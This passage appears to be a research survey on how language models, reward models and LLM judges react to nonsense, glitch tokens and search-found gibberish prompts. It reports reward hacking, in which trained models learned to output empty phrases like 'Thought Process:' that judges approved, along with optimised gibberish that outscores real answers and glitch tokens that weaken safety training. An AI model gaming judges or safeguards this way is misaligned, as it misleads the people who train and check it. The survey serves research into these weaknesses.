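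Predictions of this kind are far less confident than normal ones. *Exploiting Vocabulary Frequency Imbalance in Language Model Pre-training* (2025) reports that the entropy of overall token frequencies can exceed the entropy of text in context by several bits per token (one bit is 0.69 nats). Zipf's law, under which the *k*-th most common token has a probability proportional to 1/k, gives a rough estimate. With 50,257 tokens, the most common one would have a probability of 8.8%, and the entropy would be 7.6 nats. By comparison, the CIFAR-10 classifier that Hendrycks and Gimpel tested gave its top label an average probability of 77% on random noise.

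A model that fell back on these frequencies would have an average loss of 12.3 nats on uniformly drawn tokens, which is worse than a uniform guess. The model would still be working correctly, because its predictions would suit text and the experimenter would have drawn the tokens from a different distribution. A longer random string is stronger evidence that more random tokens will follow, so a very good predictor would gradually move towards the uniform guess as the string grew.

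### Measurements on empty and random prompts

Direct measurements of next-token entropy on random input are scarce. The closest comes from Hryszko (2026), in *The Randomness Floor*, which covers 31,200 generated texts from seven models. Its measure is entropic deviation, defined as

ED = 1 − H / ln V

where *H* is the entropy and *V* the size of the vocabulary. A uniform distribution scores 0 and complete certainty scores 1. Four of the models received both meaningful prompts, such as news articles and code, and "neutral" ones, such as empty strings, random characters and nonsense syllables. The three transformers among them averaged 0.338 on meaningful prompts and 0.297 on neutral ones. Mamba2, a model with a different architecture, averaged 0.670 and 0.620. Depending on the model, 87% to 93% of the deviation from uniform therefore remained without a meaningful prompt. Among the neutral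 prompts, random characters gave the transformers their lowest average, 0.268.

The transformers' result looks like what one would expect if they fell back on token frequencies. Hryszko proposes comparing it with Zipf's law for 150,000 tokens but doesn't calculate the deviation that law would give. It is 0.31, almost exactly the measured level.

However, the agreement is probably a coincidence. Each figure is an average over about 500 tokens that the model generated itself. After the first few, the model was mostly continuing its own output, and the random prompt was a small part of its input.

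The spread of the values is a more serious problem. The transformers' deviation had an average standard deviation of 0.44 within a text. A quantity between 0 and 1 with a mean of 0.3 cannot have a standard deviation above 0.46, and it reaches that maximum only if every value is exactly 0 or 1. So in about 70% of positions the distribution must have been nearly uniform, and in most of the others nearly certain. A model that assigned about equal probability to 150,000 tokens at most positions could not write prose. The software may have recorded flat placeholder values instead of the real probabilities. This would also help explain why raising the temperature, which divides the logits and should flatten the distribution, had almost no effect on the transformers' figures, because temperature changes neither a perfectly flat distribution nor a completely certain one.

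### When certainty about random tokens is correct

Suppose a string consists of 50 random tokens followed by the same 50 tokens again. The first half is unpredictable, so a model's loss there averages at least 10.8 nats per token. A model that detects the repetition can predict almost all of the second half, so its loss there should be near zero.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes a mechanism that language models learn for predicting repeated sequences of tokens. It needs attention heads in two different layers. A head in the earlier layer copies information about each token into the next token's hidden state. When token A appears again, a head in the later layer, called the induction head, can use this information to attend to the token B that followed A the first time and raise B's logit. This works for any A and B, including pairs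 that never occurred together in the training data.

Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by its behavior on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head must attend to the token that came after the current token's earlier occurrence, and must increase that token's logit. Random sequences are a good test because the model cannot succeed by knowing the language. Induction heads appear early in training, at the same time as the model suddenly gets better at using earlier parts of a text.

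*In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* describes a model whose training excluded repeated sequences of tokens from the loss, so that it didn't reward copying. The model was then tested on 1,000 repeated random sequences, where it had to predict the last token of the second copy. A normally trained model did this with high accuracy. Accuracy dropped by 66% without the reward for copying, and by 89% in a stricter version of the training. Models thus learn to copy random strings largely because normal text often repeats names and phrases.

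The effect on entropy is clearest in an experiment with natural text. Stolfo and colleagues took sequences of 100 tokens from web pages, repeated each sequence once and ran them through the smallest GPT-2. Across 100 such inputs, both the loss and the entropy fell sharply in the second half. Entropy neurons limited the fall in entropy. When the researchers stopped one of these neurons from rising above its average level in the first half, the entropy fell by up to a further 70%. The neuron slightly increases the loss when the copy continues as expected, but prevents a very large loss when it doesn't.

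A low-entropy prediction after a random string can therefore be correct, whereas 99% confidence that static shows a starfish is never justified. Whether a language model is overconfident about gibberish depends on how predictable the next token is given that gibberish.

### Tokens that training never reached

Random strings are usually made up of tokens that the model knows well. With untrained tokens, the problem is the token itself.

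Rumbelow and Watkins (2023), in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, discovered the effects of these tokens by accident. They had clustered the token embeddings of GPT models and looked up the token nearest to the centre of each cluster. The same odd strings, such as " SolidGoldMagikarp" and " TheNitromeFan", kept appearing, and many of them were among the tokens closest to the average of all 50,257 embeddings.

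They then asked a version of GPT-3 to repeat every token in the vocabulary. It repeated most of them correctly, and a second round with ChatGPT reduced the remaining few thousand to 374. They classed 241 of these as "merely confused" and the other 133 as "truly weird". The merely confused tokens were often word fragments that ChatGPT completed, such as "ysics", which it repeated as "physics". Among the truly weird tokens, ChatGPT reliably repeated " SolidGoldMagikarp" as "distribute" and " TheNitromeFan" as "182". GPT-3 responded to various tokens with evasions, insults and invented spellings, and once replied "You are a banana" when asked to repeat a string.

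These responses don't show whether the models were confident in the sense of giving their answers high probabilities. ChatGPT consistently answered "distribute", which suggests that this answer was much more probable than any other. But GPT-3 sometimes gave different answers to the same prompt even at temperature 0, where the software always picks the most likely token. Rumbelow and Watkins guess that several tokens had almost equal logits, so tiny rounding errors determined which one was picked.

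They also suspected a mismatch between the tokeniser's data and the models' training data, and Land and Bartolo later confirmed that this matters. GPT-NeoX 20B's tokeniser was built from the same data the model was trained on, and only 10 of the 993 most suspicious tokens failed Land and Bartolo's test. OLMo, another open model, reuses that tokeniser with different training data, and 178 of 993 failed. " SolidGoldMagikarp" failed in GPT-J but not in GPT-2, although both models have that token.

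Some tokens also get little or no training because byte-pair encoding keeps the intermediate pieces it creates while building longer tokens. For example, " TheNitrome" stays in the vocabulary although it occurs almost only as part of " TheNitromeFan". A single file can also create such tokens. StarCoder2, a model for writing code, has several long tokens that come from one document that repeated placeholder Latin without spaces. If developers clean the tokenizer's training data and the model's differently, whole groups of characters can be missing from the model's data. GPT-2, for example, appears never to have been trained on a tab.

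### Finding untrained tokens from the weights

One way Land and Bartolo detect these tokens is by looking for input embeddings with unusually small lengths. Training on text changes a token's input embedding only when that token appears. Many developers also use weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at every step, so the embedding of a token that never appears shrinks towards zero.

The output weights show a different pattern because, at every step, training lowers the logits of the tokens that did not come next. This pushes the output weights of all unused tokens in roughly the same direction. Researchers can average the weights of a few tokens they know to be unused, then look for other tokens whose weights point in a similar direction. This method is better for models that use one table for both input and output.

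Either score only ranks tokens by how likely they are to be under-trained. To confirm the top 2%, Land and Bartolo wrote repetitive prompts that would make a normal token very likely to come next. They counted a token as under-trained if its probability stayed below 1% in all these prompts. Because OLMo's training data is public, they could also check the scores against how often each token had occurred in training, and the two matched closely. When they ran the prompts on all 49,575 testable tokens, they confirmed 191 as under-trained, and 175 of those were in the top 2%.

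*Addressing Tokenization Inconsistency in Steganography and Watermarking Based on Large Language Models* (2025) summarises three other glitch-token detectors. GlitchHunter looks for clusters of suspicious embeddings, GlitchProber for unusual attention patterns and activity in the middle layers, and GlitchMiner for tokens that make the model's next prediction as uncertain as possible. GlitchMiner's approach suggests that glitch tokens don't usually produce high next-token probabilities, unlike fooling images, which classifiers label with high probability.

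Strange tokens aren't always rare, however. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) analyzes a model's output weights and, like Land and Bartolo's method, doesn't require running the model. In the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B, the analysis found groups of ethically troubling tokens that had apparently been too common in the training data.

### How common they are now

*GlitchPatch* reports much higher rates than the 0.1% to 1% that Land and Bartolo found. The researchers tested every token in ten open models, including several from 2026, by asking the model to repeat it, spell it and count its characters. Each model failed at least one task for 12% to 20% of its vocabulary, and failed the repetition task for about 7% to 10%.

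Most of these tokens are probably not untrained in the strict sense. The test required an exact match, so "merely confused" fragments such as "ysics" would fail it. The results also depend on the model's ability. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 failed on 22,026 tokens and the 70-billion-parameter version on 15,878, although they share a vocabulary. The figures are best read as the share of tokens that a model handles unreliably.

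Such failures can look like normal answers. When the researchers asked one model about "fort awesome", it described a library of icons. When they removed the space, the text became a single glitch token, and the model instead described a game about building forts. The researchers also sampled 2,000 glitch tokens from each of five models and used them in questions, copying tasks and code. The models failed at least one of the three tasks for 70.7% of the tokens.

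Glitch tokens can also make safety training less effective. The models gave unsafe responses to 23.4% of harmful requests with glitch tokens inserted, in a test of 1,000 requests per model. Replacing each glitch token with other tokens that spell the same text reduced this to 6.1%, so the glitch tokens themselves seem to have caused most of the failures.

Deleting the merging rules that create glitch tokens broke 6.5% of the normal tokens in Qwen3.8-27B, because some normal tokens depend on the same rules. The tokeniser needs the rule that creates the glitch token "rastructure", for example, to build "Infrastructure". *GlitchPatch* instead keeps the rules and swaps each glitch token for a tested replacement after tokenisation, which repaired 85% of glitch tokens on average.

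### Why developers can check for them before release

A vocabulary is a finite list, so developers can test every entry. Testing Qwen3.8-27B on the three tasks takes about 745,000 short prompts. No comparable check exists for fooling images or for random strings of ten tokens. Land and Bartolo recommend two checks before developers pay for the full training: converting every token to text and back to find those that no text will ever produce, and looking for under-trained tokens after a small trial run. They also recommend cleaning the text in the same way for the tokeniser, for training and for use.

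Testing tokens one at a time reveals little about how they behave in combination. Qwen3.8-27B has 248,320 tokens, which make about 62 billion possible pairs, too many to test. Some pairs do cause problems. When *GlitchPatch*'s search for replacements ignored how well neighbouring tokens worked together, its success rate on this model fell from 87.5% to 81.7%, although every token it used had passed all three tasks on its own. The results also apply only to the version of the model tested, so developers have to repeat the test after any further training.

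## Text classifiers, reward models and judges given nonsense

Language models that must output one of a few labels or a single score are the closest parallel to an image classifier, because they cannot respond to gibberish by asking what the user meant. Researchers first gave such models nonsense between 2018 and 2021, when the leading text classifiers were small specialised networks such as Google's BERT (2018) and its relatives. General-purpose models have since overtaken them, but the reward models and automated judges that developers use to train today's chatbots still work much like those classifiers.

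### Scrambled sentences

Gupta, Kvernadze and Srikumar (2021), in *BERT & Family Eat Word Salad*, mainly tested RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT. Their main task was natural language inference, in which the model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. They also used two other tasks, detecting paraphrases and classifying film reviews as positive or negative.

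They destroyed the meaning of the text in nine ways. Three changed the order of the words, by sorting them alphabetically, reversing them or shuffling them until no two neighbours stayed together. A fourth replaced the hypothesis with an alphabetical list of the premise's words. Four others used an estimate of how much each token affected the model's output. One deleted the less important half of the tokens, one overwrote that half with random tokens, one overwrote it with copies of an important token, and one replaced the whole hypothesis with a single important token from the premise. The ninth used an old-fashioned translation program, trained on examples of a single label, to produce ungrammatical text full of phrases that often go with that label.

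The researchers showed crowd workers 900 transformed sentences and 900 originals to check that the transformed ones were meaningless. The workers called 80% to 100% of the transformed sentences incomprehensible, depending on the method, and 8% of the originals.

RoBERTa usually gave the scrambled text the same label as the original. For example, it gave a 0.99 probability that a premise about reviewing history implied "Making certain distinctions is imperative in looking back on the past." When the hypothesis was sorted alphabetically into "back certain distinctions imperative in is looking making on past the", the probability was still 0.97. The table gives results for MNLI, a large inference dataset. A model guessing at random would keep its label a third of the time, and its confidence should be about 33%.

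| Change to the hypothesis | Kept its label | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Sorted alphabetically | 79.1% | 94.9% |
| Reversed | 76.9% | 94.2% |
| Shuffled | 79.4% | 94.9% |
| Less important half deleted | 69.4% | 94.0% |
| Less important half made random | 63.0% | 94.8% |
| Less important half overwritten with an important token | 49.7% | 90.5% |
| Written by the translation program | 57.0% | 95.1% |

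The table leaves out the two methods that build the hypothesis from the premise, because the original label no longer applies to their output. With these methods, RoBERTa predicted "implies" in 90.5% and 80.4% of cases. Across all nine methods, its average confidence was 94.6%, compared with 98.3% on intact text. Ten other models behaved similarly, including larger versions of BERT and RoBERTa and two older networks that process words in order.

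People did far worse than the models. When crowd workers tried to reconstruct and label the scrambled inference examples, their accuracy was close to chance at 35%, compared with 77% for intact examples. For film reviews, scrambling reduced their accuracy from 83% to 49%, also close to chance.

### Whether the words alone carry the label

Sorting the words in a sentence destroys its grammar but keeps its vocabulary, which may be enough for some tasks. A film review that contains "dull" and "lifeless" is probably negative in any word order. If the words alone determine the label, a model that gives the same answer after sorting is using real evidence.

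Gupta, Kvernadze and Srikumar trained RoBERTa only on shuffled sentences and then tested it on normal ones. On MNLI it labelled 84.6% of them correctly, compared with 87.3% after ordinary training. For film reviews the figures were 92.0% and 94.0%. RoBERTa had already learned about word order from ordinary text in pretraining, so the test doesn't fully isolate the effect of the shuffled training. But the results suggest that a model can get most labels in these datasets right without learning to use word order for the task.

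High confidence about a shuffled sentence is therefore less absurd than high confidence that static shows a starfish. The human results show that people could not read the text, but a model can use statistical links between words and labels that people don't notice. The researchers suspect that the models had learned such links, which arose by accident from how people wrote the datasets.

However, the words in these inputs cannot justify all of the confidence. RoBERTa was 94.9% confident on average about sorted hypotheses, although sorting changed its label in 21% of cases. The table also shows that confidence barely depends on how much evidence is left. When copies of one token replaced half of the hypothesis, the model kept its label only half the time, but its confidence was still 90.5%.

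### Questions cut down to a word or two

The scrambling experiments made little or no use of the model's own responses to choose the nonsense. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) used them much more in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*. Their method, input reduction, repeatedly deletes a word that contributes little to the model's prediction, and stops when any further deletion would change that prediction. They applied it to questions about a paragraph, questions about a picture, and the hypotheses in an inference task.

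One question was "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?", and the accompanying paragraph contained the answer, "Colorado Springs experiments". When the method cut the question down to "did", the model still answered correctly, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. On average, the method left 2.3 words of each question and 1.5 words of each hypothesis. Overall, confidence fell slightly on the reading-comprehension and inference tasks and rose on the picture-question task.

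Human accuracy on the paragraph questions, measured by overlap with the correct answer, fell from 81% to 32%. For questions about pictures, it fell from 76% to 41%. Feng and colleagues also deleted words at random until the same number of words remained, and asked people which version they preferred. People chose each version about equally often, so the words the model relied on looked arbitrary to them.

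The method guarantees that the answer stays the same, so the surprising results are how little text remains and how confident the model is in its answer. The model still had the whole paragraph or picture, so it may have picked out whatever people usually ask about in such a paragraph, almost regardless of the question. That would be a shortcut, like linking red stitching to "baseball" in the fooling images.

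A second inference model with a different design also used the shortcuts. When the researchers gave it 150 shortened hypotheses, it chose the same label for 81.3% of them.

### Training a classifier to reject invalid text

Gupta, Kvernadze and Srikumar tried to fix this with three standard calibration methods, which adjust a model so that its confidence matches its accuracy. All three reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy on normal text, but the model gave scrambled text the same label as the original about as often as before.

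That comparison is weak evidence against calibration, because a model can keep a label without being confident in it. Temperature scaling, one of the methods, divides all the logits by the same number, so it cannot change which label comes first. A better test is whether calibrated confidence can separate normal text from nonsense. The researchers rejected every input whose top label had a probability below a set threshold. This caught 58% of the invalid examples on MNLI and between 29% and 55% on the other four datasets.

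Training on nonsense worked much better. The researchers added "invalid" as an extra label and trained the model on examples of all nine transformations. The model then detected 97.1% of invalid inputs on MNLI, while its accuracy on normal text fell from 87.3% to 85.4%. On the other datasets, it detected between 95.2% and 99.8%, and accuracy fell by at most 1.3 percentage points.

These tests used the same nine transformations as the training. In an appendix, *BERT & Family Eat Word Salad* also tests models trained on only one kind of nonsense. A model trained on sorted text detected 99% of shuffled text, but only 41% of text with random tokens and 29% of text with deletions. A model trained on sorted premises detected about 1% or less of the examples with random tokens, deletions or machine-written phrases. Nguyen and colleagues had a similar problem when they trained a classifier to reject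 fooling images.

Feng and colleagues instead trained their models to spread probability evenly over the possible answers when the input was a shortened example. Accuracy on normal inputs hardly changed. For questions about a paragraph, the shortest version that kept the model's answer the same grew from 2.3 to 5.0 words on average, and people could answer more of these shortened questions. Training on inputs with randomly deleted words didn't help in this way. Similarly, Hein and colleagues found that image classifiers stayed certain about optimised noise after training on random noise.

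### Reward models and gibberish

A reward model reads a request and a response and outputs a single number that is meant to reflect how much people would like the response. Developers usually train it on pairs of responses that people have compared, and then train a chatbot to write responses that score highly. If responses A and B have scores r_A and r_B, the standard formula for the probability that people prefer A is

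P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))).

This is a softmax over two scores, so a single score doesn't express confidence, but the difference between two scores does.

Researchers can test every possible one-token response. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten open reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" In a small model based on Google's Gemma 2, the highest-scoring tokens included "LOVE", "felicity" and "wonder", and the lowest included slurs and words for violent crimes. The top tokens in that model were not random, but the ten models differed considerably, and they tended to overvalue common tokens.

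There are too many possible long responses to test one by one. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) compared random strings of 2,048 tokens with gibberish they found by searching for high scores. They tested two Skywork reward models, one built on Llama 3.1 8B and the other on Qwen3 8B. The Llama version ranked first on RewardBench 2, a test of how well reward models choose between normal responses. For each of 100 requests, they scored eight responses of each kind and an answer by OpenAI's GPT-5. The percentages show how often the response scored higher than GPT-5's answer.

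| Response | Llama version: average score | Llama version: beat GPT-5 | Qwen version: average score | Qwen version: beat GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's answer | +17.48 | – | +8.12 | – |
| Random tokens | −3.42 | 0% | −7.94 | 1.0% |
| Gibberish from the first search | +33.64 | 97.6% | +16.86 | 97.9% |
| Gibberish from the second search | +43.78 | 100% | +14.81 | 92.9% |

One request was for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog. The Llama version gave GPT-5's story 30.63 points and gave 43.75 to a string that repeated programming terms such as "BrowserAnimationModule" among fragments of several languages. On average, the second search's gibberish scored 26.3 points higher than GPT-5. Under the preference formula, that lead corresponds to odds of about 260 billion to one that people would prefer the gibberish.

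The contrast between random and optimised nonsense is sharper for reward models than for image classifiers. Hendrycks and Gimpel's classifiers were still fairly confident about random noise, whereas the reward models scored random tokens far below real answers. This is likely because a classifier has to put noise in one of its categories, while a reward model can give it a low score and has been trained on many poor responses. An optimiser can still search for the rare strings that the reward model scores highly.

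The high scores can also depend on length. Zhang and colleagues truncated the gibberish from the first search and scored it again with the Llama version. Up to 1,792 tokens, the average score stayed below that of GPT-5's answers. It jumped from about 7 to over 30 when they included the last 256 tokens, so scoring only the beginning of each response would not have revealed the problem.

### Judges that approve empty answers

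Developers also use general-purpose language models as judges. In one common set-up, the judge reads a question, a reference answer and a model's response, and outputs "YES" if the response matches the reference and "NO" otherwise. The judge is then a classifier with two labels, although it may have hundreds of billions of parameters.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, 2025) discovered a weakness in LLM judges when a training run went wrong. The model they were training had stopped answering questions, and in 94% of cases its entire response was "Thought Process:". The judge, Qwen2.5-72B, approved about 90% of the model's responses. Because the training rewarded whatever the judge approved, the model learned to produce this phrase without anyone deliberately searching for it.

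The researchers then gave a range of judges ten responses with no content, such as a single space, a colon, "Solution" and "Let's solve this problem step by step." They used five sets of questions, three of them in mathematics. The table shows how often each judge wrongly approved these responses. The worst case is the highest rate for any one response on any one set of questions. All the general-purpose models date from 2024 or the first half of 2025.

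| Judge | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |

Claude 4 Sonnet's worst case was a single blank space, which it accepted as the answer to 57.7% of the questions in one set of mathematics problems but to none in a set of general questions.

These responses differ from gibberish. "Solution" is a common word, and the rest of the judge's input is a normal question with a correct answer. The whole input is therefore close to normal text, so a detector for strange text would be unlikely to flag it.

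Zhao and colleagues suspect that large judges solve the question themselves and compare their own solution with the reference, ignoring the response. They found some support for this when they removed the question from the judge's input. Qwen2.5-72B's average approval rate fell from 87.6% to zero on school arithmetic and from 78.7% to 2.8% on harder mathematics, but only from 62.3% to 50.1% on open-ended reasoning questions. The theory also fits LLaMA3-8B poorly, because this small model approved 82.0% of empty answers to olympiad-level problems, most of which it probably could not have solved.

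Asking the judge to reason step by step and taking the majority of five verdicts lowered Qwen2.5-72B's approval rate on general questions from 51.4% to 5.3%, but raised it on school arithmetic from 87.6% to 95.5%.

Meaningless additions to a real answer seem to matter less. *Measuring What Matters -- or What's Convenient?* (2026) tested an automated system that uses a language model to score short written answers. Repeating the whole answer lowered the average score from 3.11 to 2.82, and adding a paraphrase of the question's scenario had almost no effect. Adding certain stock phrases raised the average slightly, to 3.28.

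### How well the fixes held

Zhao and colleagues trained new judges to reject empty answers. They cut 20,000 model-written solutions down to their first sentences, which usually just announced what the solution would do. They labelled these sentences "NO" and added them to 160,000 ordinary training examples. The smaller of the two resulting judges, Master-RM-7B, approved the ten empty responses 0.1% of the time on average and 2.9% in the worst case, although none of the ten had been in the added examples. On normal answers, it agreed with people about as well as GPT-4o did.

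In *AdvJudge-Zero*, Li, Wu and Liu (2025) then searched for new short responses that judges would approve. They looked only for text that a model might plausibly write during training, which excludes most gibberish. They tested six general-purpose judges on four sets of questions, and in 22 of the 24 combinations the new responses succeeded on more than 90% of the questions. Master-RM had approved almost none of the original ten responses in this test, but it approved at least one of the new ones on 2% to 10% of the questions, depending on the set.

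These figures count a question as a failure if any response in a large collection succeeds, which can make a judge look worse than it is. If each of 300 responses had an independent 1% chance of success, at least one would succeed on 95% of the questions. But many of the new responses were effective on their own, with a median success rate of 30.3% against the general-purpose judges. The response "Okay," alone got approval for 85% of the questions in one set of mathematics problems.

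The researchers also added the new strings to the end of a wrong solution, which is closer to what a judge would see in practice. The success rate fell to 23% or less for the Qwen and Gemma judges and to zero for Master-RM. It was still 58.1% for Omni-Judge, a specialised mathematics judge.

Li and colleagues used the new strings to retrain several judges. As with RoBERTa, the variety of the training examples mattered. Before Omni-Judge was retrained, strings found on other families of models succeeded on 30.4% of questions. The rate was 32.3% after training on a simple sample of the strings, but 10.0% after training on a sample balanced across nine types. The researchers then searched again and found 3,954 more strings, which succeeded on 12.3% of questions.

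They also tested whether a retrained judge could prevent the kind of collapse that Zhao and colleagues had seen. With the original Qwen3-30B as judge, 5 of 10 training runs collapsed on one set of mathematics problems and 3 of 10 on another. None of the 20 runs with the retrained version collapsed. However, models still learned to exploit the judge when the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model or used a different judge.

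## Unreadable prompts found by search that produce fluent answers

Researchers can also search for unreadable prompts that make a language model write a chosen response. These prompts are the closest text equivalent of the fooling images of 2014.

### How the search works

The search starts from an arbitrary string and computes the probability that the model will give the chosen response to it. It then repeatedly swaps one token for another, keeping each change that raises this probability. A ten-token prompt for GPT-2 has about 500,000 possible single swaps, too many to try at every step. Most methods therefore use the model's gradients to estimate which swaps would raise the probability, and test only a shortlist of them.

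Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues (2026), in *BayesPrompt*, explain why the result is usually gibberish. Suppose someone sees an answer *a* and wants to know which question *q* led to it. According to Bayes' rule,

P(q | a) ∝ P(a | q) · P(q)

The probability that a particular question led to an answer is proportional to the probability of the answer given that question, multiplied by the probability that anyone would write the question at all. The search maximises only the first of these. Suppose a readable question has a probability of 10⁻¹² and gives the answer a probability of 0.5, while a jumble of tokens has a probability of 10⁻⁴⁰ and gives the answer a probability of 0.9. The search picks the jumble, although the readable question is far more likely to have produced the answer.

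In a test on 371 trivia questions with a small Llama model, the search often found prompts that made the answer much more probable than the real question did. One prompt for "Sebastian Vettel" was a jumble that included "Plantae", "Batman" and, as its only obvious clue, "driver". When Nando Tezoh and colleagues instead sampled questions according to both factors, they got readable ones, such as "who the most professional racing driver is in the current century". These questions made the answer slightly less probable than the real question did. But adding the second factor to the search's score still produced gibberish if the search began with random tokens. The search apparently gets stuck near its starting point, so the missing factor only partly explains the gibberish.

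An image classifier also doesn't account for how probable its input is, because it estimates p(y|x), the probability of a label given an image, but not p(x), the probability of the image itself. A language model can compute P(q), the probability of any prompt, which makes it possible to filter out improbable prompts, but it doesn't use P(q) when it answers.

### Confident answers that are often right

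In *Unnatural language processing*, Kervadec, Franzon and Baroni (2023) measured how confident a model is after such prompts. They gave OPT-1.3b, an open model from Meta, tasks such as naming the continent where a place lies. A human-written prompt for this task was "X belongs to the continent of", where X is the place. The search produced "X Antarctica = sequelsStationrough". They also searched for embedding vectors that don't correspond to any token.

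| Prompt | Accuracy | Perplexity of the prompt | Entropy of the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 28.8% | 400 | 4.7 |
| Tokens found by search | 46.1% | 30,300 | 3.9 |
| Vectors found by search | 58.0% | – | 2.1 |

A model that assigned equal probability to all 50,265 tokens in OPT's vocabulary would have a perplexity of 50,265 on any text, so OPT did only slightly better than that on the searched tokens. Yet its predictions after them were more confident than after normal prompts. The vectors gave the lowest entropy of all. They are also the most similar to an image's pixels, because the search can adjust them freely, but a chatbot user can't type them in.

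Like fooling images, these prompts were found by search, can't be read by people, and make the network more confident than natural input does. But each prompt includes a readable place name, and the question about that place has a correct answer, whereas a fooling image has no correct label. The gibberish only has to indicate what kind of fact the model should supply, which "Antarctica" may do by suggesting that the answer is a continent.

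The model's confidence is also far below the 99% that image classifiers assign to many fooling images. An entropy of 3.9 corresponds to an even choice among about 15 tokens if the unit is bits, or 49 if it is nats. Entropy varied widely between prompts, from 1.3 to 6.4 for searched tokens and from 1.7 to 6.0 for human-written prompts. The accuracy comparison favours the searched prompts, because the search used up to 1,000 training examples per task and the human-written prompts had no such tuning.

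The two kinds of prompt activated different parts of the network. On a scale from 0 to 100, the overlap between active units was 33 to 66 for prompts of the same kind, but only 13 to 26 for prompts of different kinds. A linear classifier could use the activations at any layer to distinguish any two kinds. Units typical of human-written prompts responded mainly to ordinary words, while units typical of searched prompts responded more to symbols and fragments of code, although this contrast was weaker in OPT-1.3b than in a smaller model. Kervadec and colleagues conclude that the network has a separate pathway for unnatural input.

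### Evil twins

Melamed and colleagues, who turned "Name two ways to aerate soil." into gibberish, call such a replacement an "evil twin" of the original prompt. To measure whether two prompts have the same effect, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. They sampled responses *d* to the original prompt p* and averaged

log P(d | p*) − log P(d | p)

where *p* is the replacement. The divergence is zero only if both prompts give every response the same probability.

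For "Describe the star formation process." the search found an "evil twin", a string that began "Produ bundcules" and ended "of stars efect", with a KL divergence of 4.4 from the original prompt. Given the same sampled responses, GPT-4 guessed that the prompt was "What leads to the creation of new stars?", which had a divergence of 16.3. With natural logarithms, this means that a typical response to the original was about 80 times less probable after the evil twin and about 12 million times less probable after GPT-4's question. These ratios are for whole responses, so the difference per token is much smaller. KL divergence also rises with changes in wording and emphasis, so a good paraphrase can have a high divergence. Starting the search from GPT-4's guesses lowered the divergence for 92 of 100 prompts.

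The evil twins also worked on other models. The researchers took 100 found with Vicuna 7B, an open chat model, gave them to 13 other models and used GPT-4 to rate the responses. Gemini Pro's response got the top rating for 75 of the prompts, GPT-4's for 62 and Claude 3 Haiku's for 36, compared with 71 for Vicuna. Fooling images transferred less well between AlexNet and GoogLeNet. Many evil twins contain important words from the original prompt, such as "aerate soil", so another model could have answered from those words alone. Within the Pythia family, twins found on larger models worked well on smaller ones, but those found on smaller models worked less well on larger ones.

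### Prompts for a sentence chosen in advance

In *Talking Nonsense*, Cherepanova and Zou (2024) chose a sentence and searched for 20 tokens that would make a model write it. They call these prompts "LM Babel". The prompts are closer to fooling images because there was no question to answer. One string of word fragments made Vicuna 7B write that Marouane Chamakh "is a former professional footballer who played as a forward."

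The researchers tried 800 sentences on two sizes each of Vicuna and LLaMA-2. The search succeeded for 30% to 71% of sentences from Wikipedia, depending on the model. For sentences of up to ten tokens, the success rate was 91% on Vicuna 7B and 71% on LLaMA-2 7B, but for those with more than 22 tokens it fell below 20% and 10%, respectively. The researchers suggest that the prompt mainly controls the first few tokens, because later ones depend increasingly on what the model has already written.

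The search succeeded less than 3% of the time when the target was a random string. It could make the original LLaMA-2 write 66% of 60 sentences about Harry Potter, compared with 36% for a version that other researchers had trained to forget the books. The search therefore seems to work best for text that is already fairly likely under the model. Harmful text was no harder to produce than harmless text, which suggests that the models' safety training didn't extend to unreadable prompts.

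The researchers also compared the gibberish with a plain instruction to repeat the sentence. For Wikipedia sentences, the typical probability that LLaMA-2 7B gave each token of the sentence was 55% after the gibberish but only 15% after the instruction. For Vicuna 7B, it was 77% after the gibberish and 91% after the instruction. LLaMA-2 may have understood the instruction despite its low figure, because a chat model may begin with a phrase such as "Sure", which makes an immediate repetition less probable.

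LM Babel has some structure. Its perplexity was as high as that of random tokens, but its entropy, which measures how unpredictable each token is given the one before, was 13.08, between 13.35 for random tokens and 12.06 for natural prompts. The estimate is rough because all the prompts together contained at most 16,000 tokens, while the vocabulary has 32,000. The words in the prompts are clearer evidence of structure. Prompts meant to produce Wikipedia sentences often contained "wiki" or "Wikipedia", although the sentences themselves never did.

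Small changes usually stopped the prompts from working. Cherepanova and Zou report in their summary that fewer than 20% still worked after one token was removed, but in their detailed results they report that "over 70%" failed. Removing all punctuation disabled 97% of the prompts for LLaMA-2.

### Whether the strings mean anything to the model

These strings may exploit accidents in one network, or they may contain meaning that models can read. The first explanation fits the fragility of LM Babel prompts, while the second fits the finding that evil twins often work on other models.

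Kervadec and colleagues argue that the prompts are more than a "happy accident", because some of the same units respond to searched prompts across different tasks. They also ran the search on three untrained copies of OPT-1.3b, and the resulting token prompts had 0% accuracy in nearly all cases. The effect therefore depends on what the model has learned, not only on its size.

Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, make the strongest case that unreadable prompts carry meaning. They searched for unreadable versions of short texts that two small models could translate back into the originals, and gave these versions to other models with questions in normal English. Some texts described invented people and companies, so that the models couldn't answer from memory, and others were simple arithmetic problems. For comparison, they also tested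 versions made by shuffling the original words and adding exclamation marks.

| Model and task | Original text | Shuffled words | Unreadable version |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, invented facts | 98% | 61% | 88% |
| GPT-4o, arithmetic | 95% | 25% | 53% |
| Llama-3-70B, invented facts | 97% | 73% | 93% |
| Llama-3-70B, arithmetic | 100% | 38% | 75% |

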